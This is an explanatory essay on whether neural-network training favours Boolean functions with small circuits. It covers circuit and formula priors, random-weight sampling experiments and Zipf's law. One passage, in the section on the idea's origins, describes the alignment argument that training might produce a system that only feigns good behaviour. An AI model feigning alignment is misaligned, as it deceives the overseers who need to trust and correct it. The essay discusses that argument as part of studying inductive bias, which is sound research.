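# Does gradient descent favour Boolean functions with small circuits?

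## What does it mean to say that training samples from a circuit prior?

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training is a search for weights that make the formula match a set of examples. A large network can usually represent many functions that match all the examples but differ on other inputs, and most of these functions predict badly. Trained networks nonetheless tend to predict well, so training must favour some of the matching functions over others. Researchers call this tendency the network's inductive bias. According to the circuit-prior hypothesis, training arrives at a function about as often as a Bayesian reasoner would choose it if the reasoner initially considered functions with small circuits more probable than functions that need large ones.

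### Functions, circuits and networks

Boolean functions are convenient for studying the hypothesis because there are finitely many of them for any given number of input bits. A Boolean function takes a string of n bits, each 0 or 1, and returns one bit. Its truth table lists the output for each of the 2^n possible inputs. Each row can hold a 0 or a 1 regardless of the others, so there are 2^(2^n) Boolean functions of n bits: 16 for two bits, 65,536 for four, and about 3.4 × 10^38 for seven.

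A truth table lists a function's output for every input, and a Boolean circuit is one way to compute those outputs. The blog post *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (2025) describes circuits as fixed hardware, in contrast to an algorithm that runs step by step. Input bits pass through gates such as AND, OR and XOR, each of which reads at most two bits and outputs one. There are no loops, but one gate's output may feed several later gates. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. For example, a circuit can check whether four bits are all 1 by computing the AND of the first two, the AND of the last two, and then the AND of those two results. This circuit has size three and depth two.

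The circuit size of a function is the size of the smallest circuit that computes it. Some functions with large truth tables have small circuits. Parity, which outputs 1 when the number of ones in the input is odd, needs only 999 XOR gates for 1,000 bits, at depth ten, although its table has 2^1000 rows. Such functions are rare because there are far fewer small circuits than functions. Most functions need a circuit not much smaller than their table.

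A circuit's depth matters as well as its size. *Representing Functions with Deep Circuits* (McAllester, 2020) cites Johan Håstad's 1987 proof that circuits of bounded depth need exponentially many gates to compute parity, even if each AND or OR gate can read any number of bits.

A neural network can compute a Boolean function of n bits by taking the bits as numerical inputs. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed nonlinear function and passes the result on. The last neuron produces a single number, which a threshold turns into 1 if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Running the network on all 2^n inputs gives the function's truth table.

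Every setting of the weights computes exactly one Boolean function, but many settings compute the same one. Joar Skalse points out in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that you can usually rescale some weights against others, or reorder the neurons, without changing the network's behaviour. This matters below because some functions have vastly more of these duplicate settings than others.

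### The 256 functions that fit

For example, when n = 4, the truth table has 16 rows. The rule to learn is "the first two bits are both 1". The training set S consists of the eight rows in which the fourth bit is 0, with their correct outputs, and the other eight rows are hidden. A function that agrees with S can output 0 or 1 on each hidden row, so 2^8 = 256 functions fit S.

A Bayesian learner begins with a prior, a probability P(f) for every function f before seeing any data. The likelihood is the probability of the observed outputs if f is the true rule. With no noise in the data, the likelihood is 1 if f matches all eight rows and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling gives the posterior, which is P(f|S) = P(f) / P(S) for each function that fits, where P(S) is the total prior probability of the 256 functions that fit. The other 65,280 functions get probability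 0, and the odds between any two functions that fit are the same as they were in the prior.

The prior matters because it determines how the learner predicts the hidden rows. If every function starts out equally likely, each function that fits the eight training rows ends up with probability 1/256, and the learner gives 0 and 1 equal probability on every hidden row.

A circuit prior instead weights the functions by circuit size. If a gate can compute any function of two bits, only the intended rule, of the 256 functions, needs just one gate. Seven need two gates (one of them is "the first two bits are both 1 and the fourth is 0"), and the other 248 need at least three. If each extra gate divides a function's prior probability by 16, a figure chosen for illustration, the intended rule has a posterior probability of at least 41 per cent, about a hundred times its posterior probability under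 the uniform prior.

We can estimate a real network's training distribution, P_SGD(f|S), by training the network on the same eight rows thousands of times, from fresh random weights each time, and counting how often it ends up computing each of the 256 functions. Under the circuit-prior hypothesis, these frequencies should be concentrated heavily on the few functions with small circuits.

Training does not produce every function that fits the data equally often, at least for larger problems. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) considers a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999 to the power 99,999,008 functions fit the examples. The fraction of them that get even half of the unseen problems right is too small for standard high-precision software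 to compute, yet networks trained on the task generalise. *Simplicity bias in overparameterized machine learning* (2024) gives a reason not to be surprised by this. People seldom pick a function at random but instead pick a random representation of one, such as a circuit, which can give a very different distribution over functions.

### Three claims under one name

The statement that neural networks have a circuit prior can mean at least three things, and people who discuss it don't always say which.

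One is a claim about random weights. Before training, engineers draw a network's weights from a simple distribution, often a bell curve. The initialisation prior, P(f), is the probability that a network with weights drawn this way computes f. The claim is that P(f) falls steeply as the size of f's smallest circuit grows. Skalse holds that P(f) shrinks exponentially with the complexity of f, and expects that for fully connected networks the right measure is Boolean circuit size "or something very close to that". He lists this as still to be verified.

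Another claim is about Bayesian learning. Suppose we repeatedly draw random weights and discard every draw that fails to fit S. The distribution over the remaining functions is the Bayesian posterior, P(f|S), with the initialisation distribution as its prior. This claim doesn't follow directly from the one about random weights, even though conditioning preserves the relative odds of the functions that fit S. Random networks might satisfy the random-weights claim mainly by computing constants and other trivial functions very often, and almost any interesting training set rules those out. The posterior then depends on the ordering among functions that were all improbable under the prior, where a loose overall correlation with circuit size could fail to hold.

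*Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (Vaintrob and Hänni, 2026) proves a version of the Bayesian claim for one scaling of the weights. Roughly, the learner generalises from polynomially many examples in n on exactly those functions that networks of size polynomial in n can compute.

People train networks by gradient descent because drawing random weights until some happen to fit would take far too long. Gradient descent starts from a single random draw and repeatedly adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates that direction from a few examples at a time. The claim that matters most in practice is that P_SGD(f|S) is close to P(f|S), so that training inherits any bias towards small circuits that the Bayesian learner has. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues,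 2021) compared the two probabilities for a range of networks and data sets and concluded that SGD is almost a Bayesian sampler.

The gradient-descent claim can fail even if the other two are true. The posterior depends only on how much of the space of weights each function occupies, but gradient descent also has to reach those weights from where it starts. A function could take up most of the weight settings that fit the data, and gradient descent could still fail to find it if the slope of the error at a typical starting point doesn't indicate which way to change the weights.

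Parity is the standard example. When Hänni and Vaintrob presented an earlier form of their result in *A circuit prior in NN-bayes*, a reader asked whether it implied that an ordinary-sized network could learn the XOR of 1,000 bits. Hänni answered "yes for bayesian learning, no for gradient descent". Vaintrob added that, by standard results, SGD can't learn the XOR of an unknown subset of the bits. This doesn't contradict their theorem, because they don't claim that training algorithms find the posterior. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* argues that, in less extreme cases, how easily a network learns a circuit depends on the shape of the error surface around it as well as on how much information the circuit contains.

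Conversely, gradient descent could favour small circuits even if random weights did not. Hänni argues in a forum comment, *some afaik-open problems relating to bridging parametrized bayes with sth like solomonoff induction*, that Bayesian conditioning and gradient descent are typically completely different learning algorithms. On that view, the good performance of ordinary trained networks is little evidence about Bayesian ones. Skalse takes the opposite position, that SGD is to a first approximation like sampling uniformly from the weights that fit the data. If Skalse is right, evidence about random weights applies to trained networks with little further argument, whereas Hänni's view would require separate evidence for each.

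### Where the idea comes from

The hypothesis descends from Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. It is Bayesian learning over all computer programs, with a prior that gives shorter programs higher probability. *Deep learning as program synthesis*, a January 2026 post, explains that the method can in theory learn anything computable, but that no computer can carry it out and even approximations are exponentially slow.

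Circuits came into this discussion as a tractable substitute for the shortest program. In a lecture at MIT, *OpenAI Meta-Learning and Self-Play* (2018), OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever argued that the shortest program that does well on the data would generalise best, but that searching for it is hopeless because a small change to a program can change its behaviour completely. With small circuits, however, he said "you can just find the best small circuit that solves your problem" using backpropagation, the procedure that computes the adjustments for gradient descent. He called this "circuit search."

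He immediately added that the search sometimes fails and that it is easy to construct artificial data sets that defeat it. The remark was also informal, and it is further from the circuit-prior hypothesis than it sounds. The circuit Sutskever had in mind seems to be the network itself, with its size fixed in advance. Finding good weights for a given network is different from preferring, among the functions it could compute, those that need the fewest gates.

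Discussions among AI alignment researchers brought the idea closer to its present form. Hänni's comment describes an ideal learner for Boolean functions. The learner assumes that a single circuit, drawn from a distribution favouring small circuits, produces the output for every input, and it conditions on the outputs seen so far. He suggests that one could explain why another learner generalises by showing that it behaves like this ideal. He considers the steps needed to show this for neural networks to be open problems, and thinks the argument could fail unless the details of the setup are right.

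These researchers care about the prior because arguments about what trained systems will be like depend on which prior they assume. One such argument holds that training will probably produce a system that only feigns good behaviour, because more possible systems feign it in training than are sincerely well behaved. That conclusion doesn't follow without an assumption about how often training produces each kind. Evan Hubinger's *Musings on the Speed Prior* therefore compares several priors, including one based on circuit size, by whether they would favour safe models and whether they would generalise well.

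### The objection that training searches parameters

Nora Belrose rejected this framing in an exchange with Hubinger about the counting argument. Belrose argued that deep learning searches over the parameters of one arithmetic circuit with a fixed structure, size and running time, rather than over programs or circuits of varying lengths, and that Solomonoff induction and circuit priors are therefore irrelevant to it.

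The description of training is correct, but the conclusion about circuit priors doesn't follow. Every setting of the parameters computes some function, so any distribution over parameters induces a distribution over functions, in which P(f) is the total probability of the settings that compute f. The size of the network is the same for every setting, but the circuit size of the function it computes can vary enormously. For example, a network with a million weights can compute "the first bit is 1", which needs no gates, by ignoring the other bits. Belrose grants that initialisation induces a prior over functions, and describes it as favouring low-frequency functions, whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little. Mingard, Rees and colleagues base their analysis of Boolean functions in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* on this induced prior, which they vary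 by changing the network's architecture.

That leaves a narrower disagreement over whether the induced distribution is related to circuit size, which its existence alone doesn't settle. Vaintrob and Hänni measure a function's complexity by the negative logarithm of its prior probability. This is a reasonable definition, but it makes "random networks favour simple functions" true of every network. Belrose and Pope make this complaint when they observe that simplicity can become just another word for likelihood. To avoid this circularity, one has to count gates without reference to any network, then check whether the functions that need few gates are the ones that networks compute most often.

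## How is a circuit prior defined, and does the definition matter?

Even a definition that counts gates without reference to a network must specify which gates are allowed, how deep a circuit may be, and how probability depends on circuit size. The two common definitions of a circuit prior both begin with a random circuit rather than a random function.

The simplicity-weighted definition gives each circuit c the weight 2^(−ℓ(c)), where ℓ(c) is the number of bits needed to write c down. The prior probability of a function f is then proportional to the total weight of all the circuits that compute it:

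P(f) ∝ Σ 2^(−ℓ(c)), summed over every circuit c that computes f.

The uniform definition fixes a maximum size S and makes every circuit with at most S gates equally likely, so P(f) is the fraction of those circuits that compute f. This definition has no explicit simplicity term, so it favours functions with small circuits only if more of the circuits up to size S compute them than compute other functions.

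### Writing a circuit down

To describe a circuit with n input bits and s gates, we can list the gates one after another, with the last one as the output. Each gate computes one of the 16 functions of two bits, which takes 4 bits to specify. Each of its two wires comes from one of the n inputs or one of the s gates, so naming the source takes log2(n + s) bits. The whole description takes about

s(4 + 2·log2(n + s)) bits.

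Parity of seven bits needs six XOR gates. Describing each gate takes 4 + 2·log2(13), or about 11.4, bits, so all six take about 68. Stating the number of gates, so that a reader knows where the description ends, adds about five more. The truth table has 128 rows and so takes 128 bits. This one circuit therefore gives parity more than 2^50 times the probability it would have if all functions of seven bits were equally likely.

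The true figure is higher because the definition sums over all circuits that compute f. There are 10,395 ways to combine seven inputs in a tree of XOR gates. For each tree, there are 32 ways to replace an even number of the six gates with their negations, which leaves the output unchanged. That makes 332,640 six-gate circuits for the same function.

Wyeth and Sturtivant (2023), in *A Circuit Complexity Formulation of Algorithmic Information Theory*, give a formal version that uses only NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1 and can be combined to build any other gate. They draw a size g, for instance with probability 2^(−(g+1)), then draw uniformly among the circuits with g gates. The number of such circuits is at most (n + g) times the product of (n + k)² for k from 0 to g − 1, since each new gate takes its two inputs from the wires already present and any wire can be the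 output. The logarithm of this count grows roughly like the wiring part of the formula above, so a circuit's probability again falls with its description length. The distribution over sizes is a free choice, and they did not show that the predictions are insensitive to it.

A preference for small circuits provably limits one kind of prediction error. Suppose a learner sees a truth table one row at a time and predicts each new row with a smallest circuit that fits the rows so far. If every such circuit gets the new row wrong, the next one needs at least one more gate. The number of these errors therefore can't exceed the function's circuit size. On seven-bit parity, a learner that can use XOR gates makes at most six such errors in 128 rows, though it may also have to guess on rows where equally small circuits disagree.

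### Why small circuits are rare

Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that almost every Boolean function of n inputs needs a circuit whose size is exponential in n. At most 2^(s(4 + 2·log2(n + s))) circuit descriptions have s gates. We can pad a smaller circuit with unused gates, so at most that many functions have circuits of size s or less. This is a tiny fraction of the 2^(2^n) Boolean functions of n inputs unless s is exponential in n.

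If s = 2^n/(4n) and there are three or more inputs, n + s is less than 2^n, so each gate takes at most 4 + 2n bits to describe and the whole circuit takes at most (1/2 + 1/n)·2^n bits. For n = 20, at most one function in 2^471,000 therefore has a circuit with 13,107 gates or fewer. Even with seven inputs, ten gates are too few for at least 98 per cent of functions.

The argument doesn't identify any of the hard functions. Carmosino, Dang and Jackman report in *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME* that for circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, the best lower bound for any explicit function in NP (roughly, one whose "yes" answers are quick to check given a hint) is only about 5n gates. If standard cryptographic conjectures hold, no algorithm can find the smallest circuit from a truth table in time polynomial in the table's length. Except in small cases, for which exhaustive tables exist,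 we can usually show that a function has a circuit of a certain size but not that it has no smaller one.

### Does a uniform draw favour small circuits?

The usual argument that a uniform prior favours simple functions comes from computer programs. *From SLT to AIT*, a post by Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, considers a learner that treats all programs of exactly L bits as equally likely. If the shortest program for f has K bits, one can append any L − K "garbage bits" that the computer never reads. At least 2^(L−K) of the 2^L programs therefore compute f, so f has a prior probability of at least 2^(−K). The prior favours functions with short programs because a shorter program can be padded in more ways.

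Something similar works for circuits if we write each one as a list of S gates, let each gate read the input bits or earlier gates, and allow any wire to be the output. Suppose f has a circuit with s gates. Every list that starts with those gates and outputs the last of them computes f, whatever the remaining S − s gates are. The share of lists that compute f is therefore at least 2^(−s(4 + 2·log2(n + s))) / (n + S), where n + S is the number of possible output wires.

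However, this is only a lower bound. A function whose smallest circuit is large might still have a great many circuits, most of them not padded copies of a smaller one. For programs, the coding theorem rules this out. Wyeth and Sturtivant note that in the standard version of Solomonoff's prior, the negative logarithm of an output's probability is within a constant of the length of its shortest program. The proof relies on a short program that can run all other programs, but a small circuit can't run larger circuits.

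In a forum comment, Hänni therefore lists the step from the uniform prior to the simplicity-weighted one as an open problem. The explanation of generalisation he was assessing likens random weights to uniformly drawn circuits, so it supports no conclusion about simplicity without this step. He suggests that for data from a function with a small circuit, a uniform prior might work only up to some maximum circuit size. Whether it works might also depend on the type of circuit or the language used to describe the circuit.

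There is good reason to take this worry seriously, because the padding argument needs room for idle gates and many natural kinds of circuit have none. Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* observes that most random circuits with many layers compute a constant, always 0 or always 1. A uniform prior over such circuits favours simple functions so strongly that it leaves almost no probability for interesting ones. Reversible circuits, whose gates never lose information, seem to have the opposite problem. The same post cites a conjecture that random reversible circuits of moderate depth are pseudorandom permutations, meaning that no efficient test can tell them from a random reshuffling of all possible strings.

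In *Why AI works*, Fink (2026) calculates exact probabilities for one layered design. In the smallest case, two input bits feed two gates, and a third gate reads their outputs. Each gate can be any of the 16 two-bit functions, which gives 4,096 circuits. Each constant function comes from 680 of them, AND from 216, XOR from 168, and the function that returns the first input bit from 168. This ordering doesn't follow circuit size, since returning the first bit needs no gates, while AND and XOR need one each. A function's probability depends only on the number of ones in its truth table, because each first-layer gate is equally likely to have any truth table, so shuffling the rows makes no difference.

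Fink describes the result as an exponential bias towards simple functions, but in this design a function is "simple" if its truth table has few ones or few zeros. In wider versions, each gate takes input from every wire in the layer below. With six inputs, each constant function has a probability of 0.1 per cent after nine layers and 48.4 per cent after 243.

### What mathematicians have proved about random formulas

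The link between probability and size is much better understood for formulas, which are circuits in which each gate's output feeds at most one other gate. A formula is a tree with the output gate at the root and input bits or their negations at the leaves. A formula that uses an intermediate result twice must compute it twice. Its size is usually measured by the number of leaves, and L(f) denotes the size of the smallest formula for f.

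One way to draw a random formula is to pick uniformly among the binary trees with m leaves, flip a coin at each internal node to choose AND or OR, and label each leaf with a random input bit or negated bit. Hanno Lefmann and Petr Savický proved that as m grows, the probability of each function approaches a limit P(f). They also bounded this limit in terms of formula size. Broutin and Mailler (2015), in *And/Or trees*, state the result as

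exp(−c₁·L(f)·log n) ≤ P(f) ≤ exp(−c₂·L(f)/n³),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. Chauvin, Flajolet, Gardy and Gittenberger later improved the n³ to n². That still leaves a wide gap. With seven inputs, and ignoring the constants, the exponent in the lower bound is nearly a hundred times the one in the upper bound. The bounds therefore don't rule out that a function with a long formula is more probable than one with a somewhat shorter formula.

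Jakub Kozik obtained a much sharper result by fixing the function and letting the number of available inputs, n, grow. P(f) is then within constant factors of 1/n^(L(f)+1), so each extra leaf in the smallest formula divides the probability by about n. For the function "x", which needs one leaf, the exponent is 2. The formula "x OR (x AND G)" equals x however large G is, so only two leaves near the root need the right label, one to express the function and one to cancel G. Each has that label with probability 1/(2n), so the probability that both do is proportional to 1/n^2.

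This is the padding argument again, but Kozik's theorem also gives the upper bound that is missing for circuits. Large formulas that compute f in some other way outnumber the padded ones by at most a constant factor. But that factor may depend on f, and the theorem concerns functions that ignore most of their inputs, so it doesn't establish how probable seven-bit parity is among functions of seven bits.

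The shape of the tree matters too. Broutin and Mailler show that if the leaf nearest the root gets ever further away as the trees grow, as it does in perfectly balanced trees, the formula almost certainly computes a constant. An ordinary layered neural network resembles a balanced tree because its inputs enter only at the bottom, so Kozik's theorem may not apply to such networks, even as an analogy.

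Changing how size is measured has a milder effect. Daxner, Genitrini and colleagues (2014), in *The relation between tree size complexity and probability for Boolean functions*, allowed gates with more than two inputs and counted every node of the tree, not just the leaves. They again found that a function's probability falls as a power of n, with the exponent set by the function's complexity. But the constant functions keep a fixed share of the probability as n grows, whereas their share shrinks like 1/n when only leaves are counted.

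None of these theorems gives a bound in terms of circuit size. The branches below a gate in a random tree share no gates, so one can calculate the probability of each function from the probabilities for smaller trees. In a circuit, two inputs to a gate may both depend on the same earlier gate, so the same calculation doesn't work.

Formula size is also a poor substitute for circuit size. The shortest AND/OR formula for the XOR of two bits contains each bit twice. If we build parity by repeatedly splitting the inputs in half, the number of leaves quadruples each time the number of inputs doubles, which gives 64 leaves for eight bits and over a million for 1,024. V. M. Khrapchenko proved in 1971 that no AND/OR formula for parity on these inputs has fewer leaves. A circuit that reuses its gates needs only 21 AND/OR gates for eight bits and 3,069 for 1,024.

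### Gate sets and depth

Claus-Peter Schnorr proved that if negation is free, the smallest AND/OR circuit for the parity of n bits has exactly 3(n − 1) gates. Carmosino and colleagues use this theorem in their work on parity. If XOR gates are allowed, the smallest circuit has n − 1 gates. For seven bits, that means 18 gates without XOR and six with it.

The AND of seven bits takes six gates whether or not XOR gates are allowed. A prior that allows XOR gates therefore treats AND and parity as equally complex, while a prior without them gives parity a circuit three times as large. Seven-bit parity may not even count as simple under the second prior. Describing an AND/OR gate takes one bit for its type, two bits for which inputs are negated, and 2·log2(25) bits for its wiring. The 18 gates in the parity circuit take about 221 bits, well over the 128 bits of the truth table. Parity's AND/OR circuit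 is shorter to describe than its truth table only for nine or more inputs.

Wyeth and Sturtivant consider it an advantage of circuits that their size, unlike program length, doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of universal computer, and that converting between gate sets is simple. But changing the gate set can affect probabilities more than changing the universal computer does. Goodfire's post explains that moving to another universal computer adds at most a fixed number of bits to every program, the length of a simulator. Replacing XOR gates can triple a circuit's size, which roughly cubes its probability because probability falls exponentially with size. Hänni likewise expects different choices of circuit and description language to give "probably genuinely different priors", and suggests choosing whichever best fits a proof about networks.

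Whether this matters depends on how precise the claim is. Vaintrob and Hänni's theorem depends only on whether a size is polynomial in n, so a factor of three doesn't affect it. But that factor could greatly affect an experiment that counts how often training arrives at each of the 256 functions in the earlier example.

Depth can matter far more than a factor of three. A tree of XOR gates computes seven-bit parity at depth three. If we allow only an OR of ANDs, the shortest expression has 448 inputs, counting repeats, and a prior restricted to such expressions would put parity among the least probable functions. Neurons avoid this limit because each can read every input and compare the number of ones with a threshold. One hidden neuron can detect at least one 1, the next at least two, and so on up to n, the number of inputs. If the output neuron adds these signals with alternating signs,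 the total is 1 when the number of ones is odd and 0 when it is even. In the discussion of *A circuit prior in NN-bayes*, Vaintrob mentions that Hänni has a depth-two construction for the XOR of 1,000 bits. A prior over shallow circuits of neurons can therefore give parity far more probability than a prior over equally shallow circuits of AND and OR gates.

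## Which Boolean functions do networks with random weights compute?

The most direct way to estimate P(f), the initialisation prior, is to draw a network's weights at random many times, run the network on every input after each draw, and record the truth table. The share of draws that produce f's truth table estimates P(f). Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) did this in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, using a network with seven input bits, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and about 2,000 adjustable numbers. ReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

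Some functions of seven bits came up very often. If all 2^128 functions were equally likely, even the largest sample, of 10^10 draws, would be unlikely to contain any function twice. The estimated probabilities covered as many orders of magnitude as the sample size allowed, and drawing the weights from other distributions changed this spread very little.

The functions that appeared often in the sample all had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. To compute this complexity, one writes the truth table as a 128-bit string and reads along it, cutting off a piece whenever the current stretch has not occurred before. A repetitive table yields few pieces, so its complexity is low.

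### Why the result is an upper bound

Valle Pérez and his co-authors expected this pattern because of a general bound from algorithmic information theory, the study of how short a description of an object can be:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is an estimate of f's complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f.

The idea behind the bound is that probable functions have short descriptions. Suppose a short program can calculate the probability P(f) of every function f the network might compute, given unlimited time. A standard coding method then assigns each function a code word of about log2(1/P(f)) bits, and the program and code word together describe f completely. A function with probability 1/1,000 therefore has a description only about ten bits longer than the program, so it can't be very complex.

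The bound allows a function with a short description to be improbable. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) finds many simple but improbable patterns in other systems, including the shapes of RNA molecules, and argues that researchers should expect them by default. A network that computed all functions equally often would also satisfy the bound, so the bound doesn't show that a network favours any function.

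The argument also does not bound circuit size. To recover f from its code word, the program has to work through the probabilities of all the functions, and there is no reason to think a small circuit could do this.

Valle Pérez and his co-authors tested a measure that sounds close to circuit size, the size of the smallest Boolean expression for f, and found that functions with larger expressions were less probable. However, the algorithm they used considers only expressions that are an OR of ANDs, and for parity these are far larger than a circuit of XOR gates. If random networks almost never computed parity, that would therefore fit the correlation well, even though parity has a small circuit.

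### What a single neuron computes

A perceptron is a network with one neuron, which outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its n input bits is positive and 0 otherwise. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) proves that if the neuron adds no constant to this sum, and each weight is as likely to be negative as positive, whatever its size, then the number of ones in the truth table is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2^n − 1. Each number therefore has probability 2^(−n).

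The proof draws each weight in two steps, first its size and then its sign. Fix the sizes, and let N be the set of weights that get a minus sign. For each input string, collect the positive weights whose bits are 1 and the negative weights whose bits are 0. The neuron outputs 1 exactly when the sizes in this collection add up to more than the sizes in N. The 2^n inputs produce each of the 2^n subsets of the weights exactly once. The number of inputs on which the neuron outputs 1 is therefore the number of subsets with a larger total than N, which is N's place when the subsets are ranked by total size. Each choice of signs gives N a different place, and all 2^n choices are equally likely.

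With seven inputs, the function that always outputs 0 therefore has probability 1/128. Seven perceptron functions have exactly one 1 in their tables, and they share another 1/128, so each has probability 1/896. Far more functions have about 64 ones, but those with exactly 64 also have a total probability of only 1/128. On average, a function is much more likely if its table has low entropy, meaning that it is nearly all zeros or nearly all ones.

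Low entropy implies a kind of simplicity, because one can write a short formula for a function with few ones by listing the inputs that produce them. But a function with many ones may be simpler still, and here the perceptron can reverse the order that a circuit prior would give. Compare these two functions:

- "The first bit is 1" needs no gates. The perceptron computes it only if the first weight is positive, the other six are negative, and the first is larger than the other six combined.
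- "The first bit is 1 and the other six are 0" needs six gates. The signs must be the same, but now the first weight only has to be the smallest in size.

If the weights come from a uniform distribution centred on zero, the first function, which needs no gates, has probability 1/645,120. The second, which needs six, has probability 1/896, so it is 720 times as likely. With weights from a bell curve the gap is smaller, but the second function is still more likely.

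A perceptron can't compute XOR, so this is only limited evidence about larger networks. Mingard and colleagues proved that in very wide networks, each added ReLU layer strengthens the bias towards low entropy. They also found some bias among functions with the same number of ones. Of the perceptron functions with 64 ones, some of the most frequent are simple, such as the one whose truth table alternates between 0 and 1. This second bias was weaker when they drew the weights uniformly, so it depends on the weight distribution.

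### Ordered and chaotic weights

The first sampling experiments used ReLU networks, and the result depended on using ReLU. Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, repeated the seven-bit experiment with 10,000 draws. With ReLU, one function accounted for more than 10 per cent of the draws. They then replaced ReLU with erf, an S-shaped function that levels off for large positive and negative inputs. The bias faded as they increased the typical size of the weights, until no function came up twice.

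They also calculated that very wide erf networks with 32 layers, large weights and no added constants compute only odd functions, whose output flips whenever all the input bits flip. These networks compute every odd function equally often. There are 2^64 odd functions of seven bits, including parity and "the first bit is 1", which are no more likely than any of the others.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard and colleagues used this effect to adjust the strength of the bias. They took ten-layer networks with seven inputs and the S-shaped activation function tanh, and drew each network's weights 10^8 times from normal distributions with standard deviations from 1 to 8. Small weights put a network in the ordered regime, where each layer makes the signals from different inputs more alike. Large weights push neurons to the flat ends of the tanh curve, where they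 act like switches. This puts the network in the chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. As the standard deviation rose, P(f) depended less and less on Lempel-Ziv complexity in the tanh networks, but this dependence barely changed in ReLU networks.

To see how strong the bias has to be, one must also count functions. There are about 2^K descriptions with K bits, so the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each of them has probability 2^(−aK), then together they have probability

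2^K × 2^(−aK) = 2^((1−a)K).

When a is 1, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is equally likely. When a is 0.9, the functions with complexity 120 are together about a thousand times as likely as those with complexity 20, even though each one is far less likely.

The tanh networks showed both kinds of behaviour. At a standard deviation of 1, the total probability was nearly the same at every level of complexity. Mingard and colleagues estimate that at a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but there are so many complex functions that nearly every draw produced one. Even after seeing some data, a learner with this prior would usually put most of its probability on complex functions that fit.

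The same reasoning applies to a circuit prior. With seven inputs, about 220 functions need one gate and about 4,000 need two. The probability of a typical function must therefore fall by a factor of about 18 from one gate to two just to keep the two groups equally likely. P(f) depends on how the weights are drawn but a function's circuit size doesn't, so random networks can have a circuit prior only for some weight distributions and some kinds of neuron.

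### Zipf's law

When Valle Pérez and his co-authors ranked functions from most to least frequent, they found that a function's probability was roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank. This pattern, known as Zipf's law, also appears in how often people use words. For seven-bit functions, the formula P = 1/(88.7 × rank), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2^128, fitted their data without any adjustable constants.

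Mingard's doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), reports the same law for many kinds of network, including convolutional networks and transformers. Most of these experiments used images or other data instead of all possible bit strings, and treated each way of labelling a fixed set of 20 or 100 inputs with zeros and ones as a "function". With 20 inputs there are about a million labellings, so 10^8 draws could produce nearly all of them, and the law held until close to the last ranks. With 100 inputs most labellings never appeared, but the probabilities must add up to one, so the height of the observed part of the curve gives some information about the rest. That height matched what the law predicts.

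We would expect Zipf's law if simpler functions were more probable. If about 2^K functions have complexity K and each has probability 2^(−K), a function of complexity K has a rank of about 2^K, so its probability is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. But the law can also hold without a preference for simple functions, since it describes how steeply probability falls with rank, not which functions rank highest. Mingard found that different architectures ranked functions differently while obeying the same law, and gives an example of a prior that follows the law but ignores the inputs.

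A seven-bit version of that example is easy to work out. We draw one number at random from a bell curve, then another for each of the 128 rows of the truth table. A row gets a 1 if its own number is larger than the shared one. Every number of ones from 0 to 128 is then equally likely, and so are all functions with the same number of ones. This prior roughly follows Zipf's law and strongly favours tables with few ones or few zeros. The two constant functions each have probability 1/129, while parity and "the first bit is 1" each have probability 3.2 × 10^(−40), about a ninth of what it would be if all functions were equally likely. "The first bit is 1" has this low probability even though it needs no gates.

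Mingard argues that a Bayesian learner generalises well only if its prior falls at least as steeply as Zipf's law, but that this isn't sufficient. The priors of chaotic networks and of perceptrons with Boolean inputs fall less steeply.

### Random networks and random circuits

The circuit-prior hypothesis would be more plausible if random networks behaved like random circuits. *The Space of Functions Computed by Deep Layered Machines* (Mozeika, Li and Saad, 2020) analyses both with the same mathematics. Its circuits have very wide layers, in which every gate is of the same type and takes input from a few randomly chosen gates in the layer below. Drawing functions independently from the layer below and combining them with the gate gives the distribution of functions in the next layer. This works because two wires in such a wide circuit almost never lead back to the same earlier gate, so the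 circuits behave like random formulas.

Networks and circuits do behave alike as they get deeper, and in both cases the outcome depends on the components:

| Components | Functions computed at great depth |
|---|---|
| ReLU neurons | constants only |
| AND gates, or OR gates | a single function |
| Neurons that output only the sign of their total | all functions, equally often |
| Majority gates, which output the commonest input value | all functions, equally often |

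The last two rows assume that the first layer also receives a constant (and, for the majority gates, negated inputs). Neither outcome is a useful circuit prior, so any resemblance to one must occur at moderate depth. There, the similarity that Mozeika and colleagues found doesn't establish how the functions are ranked.

In *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor*, Fink finds that in layered circuits of moderate depth, the number of ones in the truth table is almost uniformly distributed, apart from the two constant functions, much as it is for the perceptron. At these depths, functions with equally many ones and zeros are among the least probable, whether they need many gates, like parity, or none, like "the first bit is 1". The constant functions dominate only at a depth of roughly 2^k for k inputs.

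### What the experiments can't detect

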